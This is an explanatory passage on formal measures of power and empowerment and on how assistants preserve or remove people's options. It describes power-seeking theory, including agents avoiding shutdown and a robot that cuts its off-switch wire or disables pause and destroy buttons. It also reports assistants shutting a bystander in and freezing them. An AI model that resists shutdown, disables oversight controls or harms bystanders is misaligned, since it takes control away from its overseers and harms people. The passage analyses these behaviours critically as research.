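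Finally, somebody has to choose the horizon, n. With a horizon of one step, a robot at the centre of a closed room three squares wide has the same empowerment as it would on an open field. With a horizon of 100 steps in the 10-by-10 maze, it can reach every square from every other, and its empowerment is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, everywhere. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent powerful enough to do anything from anywhere has no reason to prefer one place to another.

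That flatness is less of a problem for judging irreversible actions than for steering a robot. Every move in the maze is reversible, so no square should count as a permanent loss of options. With a long horizon, the measure leaves out temporary inconveniences and counts only losses that the agent can't repair within n steps.

### Attainable utility and POWER

Counts and empowerment make no mention of what anyone might want. *Attainable utility* does, because it is the best expected reward that an agent could still collect for one given goal from a given state. It is the optimal value function of the first section, calculated for a goal that the agent may not have. Since nobody knows which goal will matter later, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, average it over many goals:

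$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

R is a reward function drawn from a distribution 𝒟, and V\*_R(s, γ) is the attainable utility for R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, since the agent can no longer affect that reward. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step, so the result stays finite as γ approaches 1.

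Suppose each job leads to a permanent outcome whose reward is a random number between 0 and 1. After the fast cut, the robot can bring about only one outcome, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one draw. After the middle cut, it can take the better of two draws, which averages 2/3. After the careful cut, it can take the best of four, which averages 4/5. Empowerment rises by one bit at each step, but the gains in POWER shrink from 0.17 to 0.13 because each extra draw is less likely than the last to beat the best so far.

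A different distribution gives different numbers. If the next customer will want exactly one of the four jobs, with each equally likely, and the robot earns 1 for that job and nothing for the others, POWER is 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the same as the chances in the last column of the workshop table. If the customer is certain to want the one job that all three cuts allow, POWER is 1 in every case, so the fast cut does not reduce it. Turner and colleagues point out that the right distribution can give the highest POWER to any state, even a dead end that the agent can never leave. Their theorem that optimal policies tend to keep options open therefore holds for most distributions, but not all.

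They also prove that if an agent can certainly move from one state to another in one step, and certainly move back in one step, the POWER of the two states differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A larger drop means that the agent can't return so easily. A smaller drop doesn't show that the agent can return, since it can permanently exchange one option for another that is just as good on average without changing its POWER.

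Turner and colleagues report that POWER gives sensible results in some situations where empowerment does not. For example, a traveller goes to Ayton or Beeford on the first day and to Carlby or Denham on the second, where the journey ends. On one road network, Ayton leads only to Carlby and Beeford only to Denham. On a better network, both first-day towns lead to both second-day towns. On either network the traveller can be in two places after one day, two days or twenty, so empowerment is always 1 bit. But the better network allows four journeys instead of two, including Ayton to Denham, which the other network rules out. With random rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.5, POWER is 0.67 on the better network and 0.62 on the other.

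Empowerment can also depend on the exact number of days over which it is measured. If a ferryman must row from harbour to one of two islands one day and return the next, his empowerment is 1 bit over any odd number of days and 0 over any even number. POWER discounts later days smoothly and gives 0.59 at γ = 0.9, which is between its values for one permanent option and two.

POWER better reflects the value of the options an agent retains, but it takes more computation because each goal in the distribution is a separate planning problem. It also assumes that the agent would pursue every goal perfectly. That may be a fair approximation for a capable program, but it is a poor one for a person using a complicated machine.

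### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure for people. It begins with a list of goals that a person h might have, each of them a set of states that the person might want the world to be in. For each goal g, C_h(s, g) is the chance that the person would reach it from state s if they tried, reduced by a discount for delay. Individual power combines these chances:

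$$W_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent ζ sets how much reliability matters. With ζ = 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has individual power of log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. A person who can try for any of four outcomes, each with a 50% chance of success, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. With ζ = 1, both would have 1 bit. If the workshop's owner wants one of the four pieces and the blade works 70% of the time, individual power with ζ = 2 is log₂(4 × 0.49), or 0.97 bits.

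*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives this formula from a list of conditions. One is that adding an unreachable goal should change nothing. Another is that a delay affecting all goals alike should never reverse the order of two situations, which requires the sum to use a power of C. Shifting some chance of success from a less likely goal to a more likely one should increase the person's power, which requires ζ to be above 1. Power should also add up across unrelated parts of life, so that someone with 1 bit in one and 2 bits in another has 3 bits in total, and this requires the logarithm.

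None of these conditions requires ζ to be 2. Heitzig and Potham justify that value by symmetry. A person who fully controls which of four outcomes occurs has 2 bits. If the same outcome occurs whatever the person does, they have 0 bits. If chance alone picks one of the four, the formula gives (1 − ζ) × 2, which is −2 bits when ζ is 2, as far below zero as full control is above it. Empowerment is 0 in both of the last two cases. Symmetry is a weak reason for treating a half chance of reaching a goal as worth a quarter of a certain one. Evidence about how people weigh unreliable options would be a better reason.

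Individual power differs from the other measures mainly in using a model of how the person actually behaves. Suppose a person facing a menu is about 7.4 times as likely to pick the item they want as any one of the others. With six items, they choose correctly about 60% of the time, and their individual power is 1.09 bits. With twenty items, they choose correctly only 28% of the time, and their individual power falls to 0.65 bits. Their empowerment would rise from 2.6 bits to 4.3, because it doesn't account for their mistakes. For this person, Heitzig and Potham's formula for the best menu size, with ζ = 2, gives about six items.

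The drawback of this realism is that any error in the model becomes an error in the measure. If a designer underestimates people, taking options away from them will appear to increase their power.

### From individual power to empowerment

Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as large as empowerment for a fully rational person making a single choice, when each outcome counts as a goal and ζ = 1. By this version of the measure, the owner with the unreliable blade has log₂ 2.8 = 1.49 bits of individual power, compared with 0.64 bits of empowerment. The inequality may not hold when the person makes mistakes, because mistakes lower individual power but don't change empowerment.

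Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connect the two measures in a way that also allows for imperfect behaviour. They use a quantity in between, *goal revelation*, which is the mutual information between the goal G that a person pursues and the whole sequence of states ξ that follows. It measures how much someone watching the events could learn about what the person wanted. Their main result is a chain of inequalities:

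$$B(s)\;\le\; I(G;\xi\mid s)\;\le\; I(\mathbf{A}_h\to\xi\mid s)\;\le\;\mathfrak{E}_h(s)$$

The first term is a floor computed from individual power, and not individual power itself, which can be larger than everything else in the chain. For N equally likely goals, the floor is

$$B(s)=\log_2 N-h_2(e)-e\log_2(N-1),\qquad e=1-\frac{2^{W_h(s)}}{N}$$

where h₂(e) is the entropy of an event with chance e. The floor is zero once e reaches the error rate of blind guessing, (N − 1)/N.

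The floor holds because an observer can guess the person's goal by looking at which goal came true. If the person usually succeeds, the guess is usually right, so the events must carry information about the goal. Fano's inequality, a standard result that links error rates to information, converts the success rate into a minimum amount of that information in bits. The argument requires that at most one goal can come true in the period considered and that none is already true at the start.

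The next term in the chain, I(**A**_h → ξ), is the information that flows from the person's actual actions into the events that follow them. A goal can affect the world only through what the person does, so the events can't carry more information about the goal than they receive from the actions. Empowerment is the upper bound because it is the maximum of this information flow over all ways of acting, including the person's actual one. Empowerment here means the version with feedback, measured on the whole sequence of states.

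All four terms can be equal. For the owner with the unreliable blade, each is 0.64 bits when ζ = 1. With ζ = 2, the floor drops to 0.19 bits because squaring the chances understates how likely success is. If every goal is certain to succeed, the floor rises to log₂ N and the events reveal the goal completely.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues then show that none of this holds in reverse. In their first counterexample, a robot controls what a person's actions can affect. It can let the person enter any of four rooms, each of which is a possible goal, or it can lock the rooms and let the person flip seven switches that are irrelevant to every goal. The switches give the person eight choices at each of three steps, for 9 bits of empowerment. The rooms give only 13 possible histories (each room at each of three times, or no room at all), for 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment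 would therefore lock the rooms, leaving the person no chance of reaching any goal.

The result is similar if we count only final states instead of whole histories. The switches allow 64 arrangements, or 6 bits, and the rooms allow five final positions, or 2.3 bits. As with the painted name plates, the problem comes from how the state is described, and adding more switches can make the problem arbitrarily worse.

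In the second counterexample, a machine has two buttons for two goals. Each button produces its labelled outcome 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that doesn't depend on the button. An observer of the events learns 0.9 bits about the person's goal. If someone swaps the wires, so that each button does what the other should, an observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits. But the person's chance of getting what they want falls from 90% to zero, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

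The swap also leaves empowerment unchanged. This is correct in one respect, because a person who works out the wiring can press the other button and get what they want. Individual power falls to minus infinity only under the assumption that the person keeps pressing the labelled button. This measure captures what people can achieve with their current understanding, while empowerment captures what they could achieve if they understood the machine perfectly. Individual power is the better guide for a user's first day, but after a month of use, an estimate based on their original confusion would be badly wrong.

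The counterexamples are extreme by design, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state a person had eight actions, each leading to one of five outcomes with random probabilities. Every outcome was a possible goal, and the person always took the action most likely to reach their goal. On average, a state had 0.585 bits of empowerment, 0.497 bits of goal revelation and a floor of 0.274 bits.

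| Measures compared | Rank correlation across states | Same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and floor | 0.62 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and floor | 0.58 | not given |

In this test, the floor always rises with individual power, so the two rank states in the same order. A rank correlation of 0.58 therefore means that empowerment and individual power put about 79% of pairs of states in the same order. Two unrelated measures would agree on the best of 50 states only 2% of the time, so the agreement that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe as close to a coin flip is well above chance. Near misses were also common. The state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

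So in ordinary conditions, choosing by one measure will seldom lead to a state that is terrible by another. But the simulated conditions were favourable, because every outcome mattered to some goal and no button was miswired, which ruled out both problems in the counterexamples. Agreement also fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew. The simulations covered only single choices, and they used ζ = 1, which Heitzig and Potham's conditions rule out.

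### Estimating the measures in large systems

Nobody can list every state of a city or every possible action of a program that browses the web. Methods for such cases estimate empowerment from samples, usually with a neural network, and replace the exact quantity with one that is easier to calculate.

The crudest substitute is the variety of final states. Heitzig and Potham describe how Du and colleagues (2020) let an agent act at random and measured how widely its final states were spread. This takes little computation, but it has the same problem with the switches, and it counts noise that scatters the final states as influence.

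Another approach trains a second program to guess which action or goal caused an outcome. If the guesses are good, the outcomes must carry information about their causes, and the average quality of the guesses gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the two. For example, with eight equally likely actions, if the program always gives the right one a probability of one half, the bound is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. Mohamed and Rezende introduced this method for agents in 2015. A low estimate may mean that the agent has little influence or that the second program needs more training.

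Myers and colleagues (2024) train a network to represent states in a way that distinguishes futures that followed an action from futures that didn't. They use these representations to help people without first working out what those people want.

Agents built on language models act and observe through text, and the possible sequences are far too many to enumerate. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates the mutual information between an agent's actions and later states from records of text interactions. In language games and web browsing, these estimates correlated strongly with how well the agents did on tasks. Such an estimate reflects what an agent did, so by the chain of inequalities it can only be a lower bound on what the agent could have done. For example, if an agent held a password for months without using it, records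 of its behaviour would show little of the influence the password gives it.

Estimates of individual power are at an earlier stage. Heitzig and Potham can calculate individual power exactly in small worlds by working backwards from the final states. They also tested a learning version on a small grid where a locked door blocked a person's way and every open square was a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside. For larger worlds, they propose sampling goals and training networks, but they are unsure whether the robot's part of the training would converge.

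A designer whose system is already in use can measure something more modest from its logs. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a second lower bound on goal revelation that needs only the share of sessions in which people reached the goal they pursued and the average number of goals a session satisfied, intended or not. This bound also allows for sessions that satisfy several goals at once. Suppose there are ten possible goals, people reach theirs 80% of the time, and an average session satisfies two. A session then satisfies a randomly chosen goal 20% of the time, and the bound is 1.2 bits.

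The logs have to record what people were trying to do, which is often the hardest thing to find out. The bound also rises when people do worse than chance. If they never reached their goals in the same system, the bound would be 0.32 bits, so anyone using it also has to check the success rate.

### What speaks for each measure

The robot with the unreliable blade shows how much the choice of measure can matter. The table below assumes that the middle cut always leaves two reliable jobs. Its last column gives the blade reliability above which the careful cut scores higher than the middle one.

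| Measure | Middle cut | Careful cut, perfect blade | Careful cut, blade right 70% of the time | Reliability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable outcomes | 2 | 4 | 4 | any |
| POWER (each job equally likely to be wanted) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 50% |
| Individual power, ζ = 2 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0.97 bits | 71% |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0.64 bits | 81% |

With a blade that works 70% of the time, a robot guided by the count or by POWER would make the careful cut, and a robot guided by individual power or empowerment would make the middle one. If the next job is worth 5 and a wrong piece is worth nothing, the careful cut is worth 3.5 on average and the middle cut 2.5, so the careful cut is the right choice. POWER favors it for a good reason, since its distribution of goals is the list of jobs with their true probabilities. The count favors it only by luck, because a robot guided by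 the count would still make the careful cut with a blade that worked 30% of the time.

That makes POWER the closest of the four measures to option value, but only if the distribution of goals is accurate. A designer who knows the future jobs exactly can put them straight into the reward. POWER is therefore most useful when the designer has only a rough idea of the possible goals, can draw a few hundred samples from it, and is working in an environment where a planning program can solve each one. The designer doesn't have to set a fixed horizon, but the discount factor has much the same effect.

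Empowerment can be calculated without a list of goals, from the probability of each outcome, a horizon and a description of the state. The description then determines which options count, as a list of goals otherwise would. If it contains only things that people care about, empowerment is a reasonable measure of options when nobody can say what the future tasks will be. But if the description is taken from raw camera images or the full contents of a computer's disk, empowerment will mostly measure control over bits that matter to no one.

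A plain count has the same dependence and also ignores reliability. But it needs only a list of which actions lead where, and an ordinary search can calculate it. In a deterministic world it ranks states exactly as empowerment does, so there is no benefit there in calculating empowerment, which is harder.

Individual power is the only one of the four measures that allows for a person's mistakes, which matters when the options belong to someone other than the agent. It needs a list of goals, a model of how people would pursue each one and a value for ζ. Like the description of the state, the list can distort the result. If it includes eight colours of name plate as separate goals, the fast cut scores 3 bits and the middle cut scores 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest avoiding a separate list by treating every state as a goal, but the result then depends again on how the states are described. POWER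 avoids the problem with the colours if the designer divides the chance of a name plate among its eight colours instead of giving each colour the weight of a whole job.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that if a robot told to maximise individual power has any influence over which goals are on the list, it can raise its score by adding trivial goals that are easy to reach, without giving anyone a new option. The designer should therefore settle the list before the robot starts work and keep it out of the robot's control.

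## Deciding whose options to keep

Suppose the workshop robot has an off switch, and there is a 20% chance that its owner will use it before the robot finishes its next job. The robot can do any of four jobs, and the owner can order any of them or turn the robot off. While the switch works, the robot has 1.6 bits of empowerment, because one time in five the owner turns it off, whichever job it chooses. If it cuts the wire to the switch, its empowerment rises to 2 bits. The owner's empowerment falls from 2.3 bits to 2, because the owner can now bring about only four outcomes instead of five. A robot will therefore cut the wire if it maximises its own empowerment, but not if it maximises its owner's.

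### The agent's own options

An agent may protect its own options even if nobody tells it to, because having options helps with so many goals. Writers such as Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell argued that capable agents would tend to seek power for this reason. Turner and colleagues showed that in many environments, the best policy for most reward functions keeps options open. This answered critics who had said that Bostrom and Russell were crediting machines with human instincts, since the result doesn't require any such instincts.

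For example, an agent at a junction can turn left into a corridor that leads to room A, or right into a corridor that leads to rooms B and C, and it stays for good in the room it enters. If the corridors are worth nothing and the rooms are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order, there are six ways to assign the rewards. Room A is the best room in two of them, and B or C is the best in the other four. The right turn also leads to higher POWER (attainable utility averaged over goals), just as the middle cut left the workshop robot with more POWER than the fast cut did.

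The proof does not depend on these numbers. If a reward function makes left the better turn, swapping the rewards of A and B and those of the two corridors makes right the better turn, because the agent can do on the right everything it could do on the left. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, so left can't have a majority. More reward functions favour right than left because some make C the best room. Turner and colleagues use "most reward functions" to mean most of the versions that result from shuffling one function's rewards among the states.

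The argument requires the futures on the right to include an exact copy of the futures on the left, with different states in the same roles. It also requires that the agent have no other way into either branch. Making the right-hand corridor one step longer would break this symmetry. Turner and colleagues also prove a version for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. For these agents, only the places where they can end up need to match, so the length of the corridor doesn't matter.

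This second version covers shutdown. An agent that someone has switched off stays in one state. If a robot can end up either off or in any of 99 other states, each state has a different reward. When those rewards are shuffled, "off" has the highest one in only one case out of 100. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal for a patient agent to avoid being switched off. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would "generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They also find that most reward functions favour survival in the video game Pac-Man, although few of them resemble the game's own score. A player who dies ends on one final screen, while a player who survives can reach thousands of other outcomes.

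But designers don't choose reward functions by shuffling. A designer who wants a robot to switch off on request can reward it for doing so, and the theorem doesn't give the probability that the designer will get this right. Turner and colleagues accept this, though they suspect it may be hard to write a reward function without bad incentives.

The theorem is also about optimal policies, in environments with a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe. Training produces a policy that did well in the situations it encountered. If nobody tried to switch the system off during training, the theorem doesn't settle what the system will do when somebody tries. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to also apply to trained systems, but don't prove it.

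In the standard vase example, the robot breaks the vase because its reward covers only the box and going around takes time. The theorem describes most reward functions, and this one is an exception. Breaking things usually removes options, so most optimal policies should avoid it, and Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase straight away. That may seem reassuring, but designers often write reward functions like the one in the example.

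The reassurance also covers only options the agent itself could use. Cutting the wire to an off switch may be as irreversible as breaking a vase, but it adds to the robot's options while reducing the owner's. A robot that spares the vase to keep its own options open therefore has the same reason to cut the wire. Turner and colleagues write that nobody yet formally understands when agents that seek POWER take it away from others.

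### Leaving the key for someone else

An agent can take away another agent's options without losing any of its own. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes a grid world in which two agents must each make a box in a locked factory that has only one key. If the first agent finishes its box and leaves with the key, it has completed its task and can still open the factory, but the second agent can't get in.

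Earlier methods for avoiding side effects had considered only the acting agent's ability to carry out future tasks. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues instead reward an agent, on the last step of its task, for what others will be able to achieve afterwards:

$$r'(s,a,s')=\alpha_1\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_{V}P(V)\,V(s')$$

Each V is a value function that someone acting later might have, and P(V) is its probability. The weights α₁ and α₂, called caring coefficients, set how much the agent's own reward and the others' prospects count. The agent doesn't need to know how many others there are or what actions they can take, as long as it has a list of such value functions.

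In another version, both agents work at the same time, and the first agent receives a share α₂ of the second agent's reward at every step. Each agent loses 1 unit of reward per step, and the second agent loses another 100 if it never finishes.

| Weight on the second agent, α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
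| Between 1/90 and 1 | Uses the key, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Waits for the second agent to finish first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 by returning the key and spares the second agent a loss of 90, so it returns the key once the weight it gives the second agent's losses exceeds 1/90. By waiting, it loses 8 and spares the second agent 8, so it waits only if that weight exceeds 1. Any weight between 1/90 and 1 leads to the same behaviour, so a designer could be wrong by a factor of ten and still get the key returned. The range is this wide because the first agent loses far less by returning the key than the second agent would lose without it.

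When there are several other agents, the designer also has to decide how to combine their prospects. In another grid, six agents play with a doll, one after another, and the first chooses where to leave it. If the first agent's reward depends on the average of the others' prospects, it leaves the doll close to most of them. If the reward depends on whoever is worst off, it leaves the doll where the farthest player has the shortest walk. If the reward falls when others lose but doesn't rise when they gain, the agent leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would harm one player.

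The agent receives the extra term only when it finishes, so an agent that has harmed others can avoid the penalty by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the agent will finish if every step has a negative reward and future rewards aren't discounted. They don't provide a way to obtain a realistic list of value functions, or to compare rewards that agents measure on different scales.

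### Helping people without guessing their goals

Assistance by empowerment avoids the need for such a list. An assistant normally guesses what a person wants and helps them get it, but a wrong guess can make its help harmful. Du and colleagues proposed in 2020 that the assistant should instead increase the person's influence over what happens. In their test, a person had to reach a goal square among obstacles that the assistant could move one step at a time. The researchers rewarded the assistant for the spread of the person's final positions, the rough substitute for empowerment described in the last section.

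Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, found a way to do this in larger environments. They measure the mutual information between what the person does now, a_t, and a state s⁺ at a randomly chosen later time, and add it up over the person's whole future:

$$\mathcal{E}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, I(a_t\,;\,s^+\mid s_t)\Big]$$

This is close to the empowerment of Klyubin and colleagues, but it uses the person's actual behaviour instead of the mixture of actions that would carry the most information.

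To estimate it, Myers and colleagues train three networks to produce lists of numbers representing the present situation together with the person's latest action, the present situation alone, and a later state. Training makes both lists for the present match those for later states that actually followed, but not those for unrelated states. Comparing how well the two lists match a later state's list shows how much the action changed the chance of that state. If adding an onion to a pot makes a finished soup four times as likely, the assistant receives a reward of log₂ 4, or 2 bits, when the soup appears. It receives no reward if the onion didn't change the soup's likelihood.

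They tested the method on Du and colleagues' obstacle task and in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. With two obstacles, their assistant was eventually about as useful as Du and colleagues' assistant, though it took longer to learn. With more obstacles, it did much better than Du and colleagues' assistant, which did worse than one that moved at random. The table shows average rewards in three Overcooked kitchens.

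| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Guessing the person's reward | Du and colleagues' measure | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Ring-shaped | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Their assistant beat the random one by 21% to 40%, while neither rival method clearly beat the random one. In the ring-shaped kitchen, their assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full. Filling the other pot might have produced a dish sooner, but following the person's lead made the person's choice matter more.

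The "person" in these kitchens was a program trained to imitate a human player, so the results show that the method works with a simulated partner. Myers and colleagues also prove that, for an assistant that looks far enough ahead, high empowerment guarantees the person a certain average reward. The guarantee rises with the square root of empowerment, so four times the empowerment guarantees twice the reward. They assume that the person can eventually reach every state and that the person's possible goals cover all states evenly. The second assumption rules out Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' irrelevant switches, which gave people plenty of control over things that no goal involved. The guarantee may not hold in a real house, where most possible arrangements of objects interest no one.

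*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes Empower, a method for training language-model assistants to increase a person's empowerment using only existing text, without user ratings. Eighteen people compared the resulting assistant with a strong alternative and preferred it 78% of the time. Their acceptance rate for its suggestions was 31% higher, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. If both figures are relative to the alternative, people accepted about 19% fewer suggestions from the assistant they preferred. In a separate test on difficult programming problems, a simulated programmer succeeded nearly three times as often with Empower as with an assistant trained to imitate examples.

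Eighteen people are too few to estimate the size of the preference well, and a person can like an assistant without having more options. Still, the drop in suggestions fits the idea behind the method, since the usual ways of training assistants often encourage them to finish the task themselves.

### The person in the hallway

All these experiments involved one person. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) added a bystander. In its small grid worlds, the user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a star, in some grids after fetching a key. Both can stand on the star at once, so they are not competing. The assistant knows neither person's goal, and its reward depends only on the user's options. Yang and colleagues tried four measures of those options, including an estimate of empowerment, Du and colleagues' measure of the spread of final states,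 and a count of reachable states.

With every measure, the assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in all four example grids. In one, it learned to push a box into a hallway, shutting the bystander in. The user would have been just as well off if the assistant had stepped aside. The assistant could have pulled the box back afterwards, but its reward gave it no reason to. A rule against irreversible actions would not have prevented this, because the push was reversible.

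Letting the assistant push boxes but not pull them didn't solve the problem. It helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much. When Yang and colleagues let it freeze the bystander for four turns, it did so more and more often during training, although it received no direct reward for that. People in these grids can't walk through each other, so a frozen bystander may be less likely to get in the user's way.

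Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the first grid by moving the key and the goal, and the assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. All 110 have the same walls, boxes and starting positions, so the result does not estimate how often an assistant would harm bystanders in a typical home. They designed the grids by hand, each with a narrow passage that only one person can use at a time, and they started the user trapped in a corner to make the contrast as strong as possible. The experiments show that the harm can occur without malice or a conflict between people's goals.

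The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 versions where the bystander had lost empowerment, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user, whom the assistant was meant to help, collected significantly less reward. Some of that loss may be unavoidable when two people share a corridor. The remedy also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, which is hard with one bystander and much harder with many, as in a hospital.

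Caring a great deal about one bystander can also harm another. In an experiment by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, the shortest path to an exit crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. An agent that gives the owner the same weight as itself takes a longer path around the garden. An agent that gives the owner ten times that weight gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer path too.

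### Adding up power across people

A plain sum of bits has a drawback when people start with very different amounts. The sum stays the same if one person goes from 1 bit to none and another goes from 10 bits to 11, even though the first has lost their last choice and the second has gone from about a thousand options to two thousand.

Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives more weight to people who have little power. If W_h is the individual power of person h, the robot's reward at each moment is

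$$U=-\Big(\sum_h 2^{-\xi W_h}\Big)^{\eta}$$

They set ξ to 1 and η to slightly more than 1. The exponent η discourages the robot from trading everyone's power now against everyone's power later, but doesn't affect comparisons within a single moment. With ξ = 1, a person with 0 bits adds 1 to the sum inside the brackets, a person with 1 bit adds ½, a person with 2 bits adds ¼, and a person with 3 bits adds ⅛. The robot tries to keep the sum small, so each further bit for the same person is worth half as much as the one before.

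Suppose Ana has 1 bit and Ben has w bits, where w is at least 1. Together they add at most ½ + ½ = 1 to the sum. If the robot takes away Ana's last choice, she alone adds 1, and Ben still adds something, however large his new power w′ becomes. In terms of the reward before the exponent η,

$$-2^{-1}-2^{-w}\;\ge\;-1\;>\;-2^{0}-2^{-w'}$$

No gain to Ben can make up for Ana's loss. Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 to get this result, which they connect to the idea that everyone should have some minimal rights.

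The protection is narrow, because the inequality involves only one other person, who already has at least 1 bit. If Ben starts with nothing, raising him to 2 bits reduces the sum by ¾, which outweighs the ½ that Ana's loss adds. Few people would object to giving priority to someone with no choices. Larger groups are a bigger problem. If Ben and Carla both go from 1 bit to 3, the sum falls by ⅜ for each of them, which is again enough to outweigh the loss of Ana's last choice. Giving one more bit to each of 1,025 people who already have 10 bits would also outweigh it.

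A higher ξ gives more protection. 2^ξ must be at least n + 1 to guarantee that no gains to n other people, each with at least 1 bit, could outweigh the loss of one person's last choice. For a thousand people, ξ must be about 10. At that value, the robot considers almost only the people with the least power, and it would refuse to improve a thousand lives if doing so took a small fraction of a bit from one badly placed person. A designer who regards some choices as rights would do better to forbid the robot to remove them than to rely on an exponent.

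Among people who all have many options, the formula allows ordinary trade-offs. The robot may take one option from someone who has 100 if it gives two more to another person who has 100, or five more to someone who has 200. When it shares out money, it will generally split it equally if each person's power in bits rises in proportion to the amount they receive.

The formula also leaves the designer to decide whose options count. Yang and colleagues' bystander would count only if the designer had included them. Myers and colleagues note that their method can empower one chosen person, and that reversing a sign makes it minimise someone's empowerment instead, which might be used against political opponents.

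### Mistakes and overprotection

An assistant that maximises empowerment gives people every option it can, including options they will misuse. Myers and colleagues' version of empowerment has the same problem, although it is based on actual behaviour. Heitzig and Potham's measure, individual power, accounts for people's mistakes, so their robot would offer fewer options to a person who chooses badly.

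The same feature lets the robot overrule people for their own good. Before handing someone a tool they might hurt themselves with, the robot weighs the power the tool would give them against the power they would lose through an injury. It provides the tool only if it considers the person rational enough. Heitzig and Potham find a similar result for a robot with a pause button and a destroy button. The robot will generally keep the pause button working and disable the destroy button, because using the destroy button would permanently deprive people of the robot's help. It may disable even the pause button if it considers itself very helpful. It might also leave people with false beliefs about one another if the truth would make them coordinate less well.

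This robot disables a button to protect its owner's options, while the robot at the start of this section cut the wire to protect its own, but the result for the owner is much the same. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether to call such behaviour undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases total human power. But the robot calculates that increase using its own model of people, which may overestimate how useful the robot is. In that case, the owner loses the button just when it is most needed.

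People also want to use their options, and using one often closes others. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child. They will have far fewer places to go on holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to obstruct them for that reason.

Heitzig and Potham count a choice as an option only if the person can actually make it. Suppose someone can leave things as they are or, with a robot's help, take an irreversible step. If the robot always refuses, the person has only one possible outcome and 0 bits from the beginning. If the robot obeys on request, the person has 1 bit until they ask and 0 bits afterwards. Obeying is therefore better, even though the request uses up the choice.

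The robot still gains something by delaying, because the person keeps the choice a little longer and can correct a mistake. In one of Heitzig and Potham's models, where people give the wrong command 10% of the time, the robot asks for confirmation twice before it obeys. Asking twice seems reasonable before deleting an archive but tiresome before closing a window. The robot asks more questions when the designer assumes that it and the person are more patient, so a designer who overestimates people's patience will build a robot that asks them too many questions.

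### When the person's goal keeps changing

In *Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal*, an MIT thesis, Mayer (2024) studied a robot that helped a person reach a goal that moved from time to time. The worlds were very small, with two or four locations, and the robot could permanently remove routes between them. When the person acted at random or nearly optimally, the robot removed more routes as the goal moved more often, although one might expect changing goals to make a helper avoid closing off options. The robot rarely removed any routes when the person acted optimally.

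A simple calculation suggests one possible reason. Suppose a person goes each turn to whichever of two rooms holds a prize, and the prize then switches rooms with probability p before the person can collect it. If the door between the rooms is open, a person who makes no mistakes collects the prize with probability 1 − p. If the door is locked, the person collects it half the time. The open door therefore adds an average of 0.4 prizes per turn when p is 0.1, but only 0.1 when p is 0.4. For someone who goes to the wrong room one time in five, those gains fall to 0.24 and 0.06.

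If locking the door saves the robot the equivalent of 0.08 prizes per turn, the robot should leave it open for both people when the prize moves rarely, but lock it only for the person who makes mistakes when the prize moves often. In the marsh example, waiting for the survey was valuable because the soil would still be the same when the council acted on the report. But a person gains much less from being free to follow a goal that has changed again by the time they reach it.

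## Mapping the trade-off between progress and retained options

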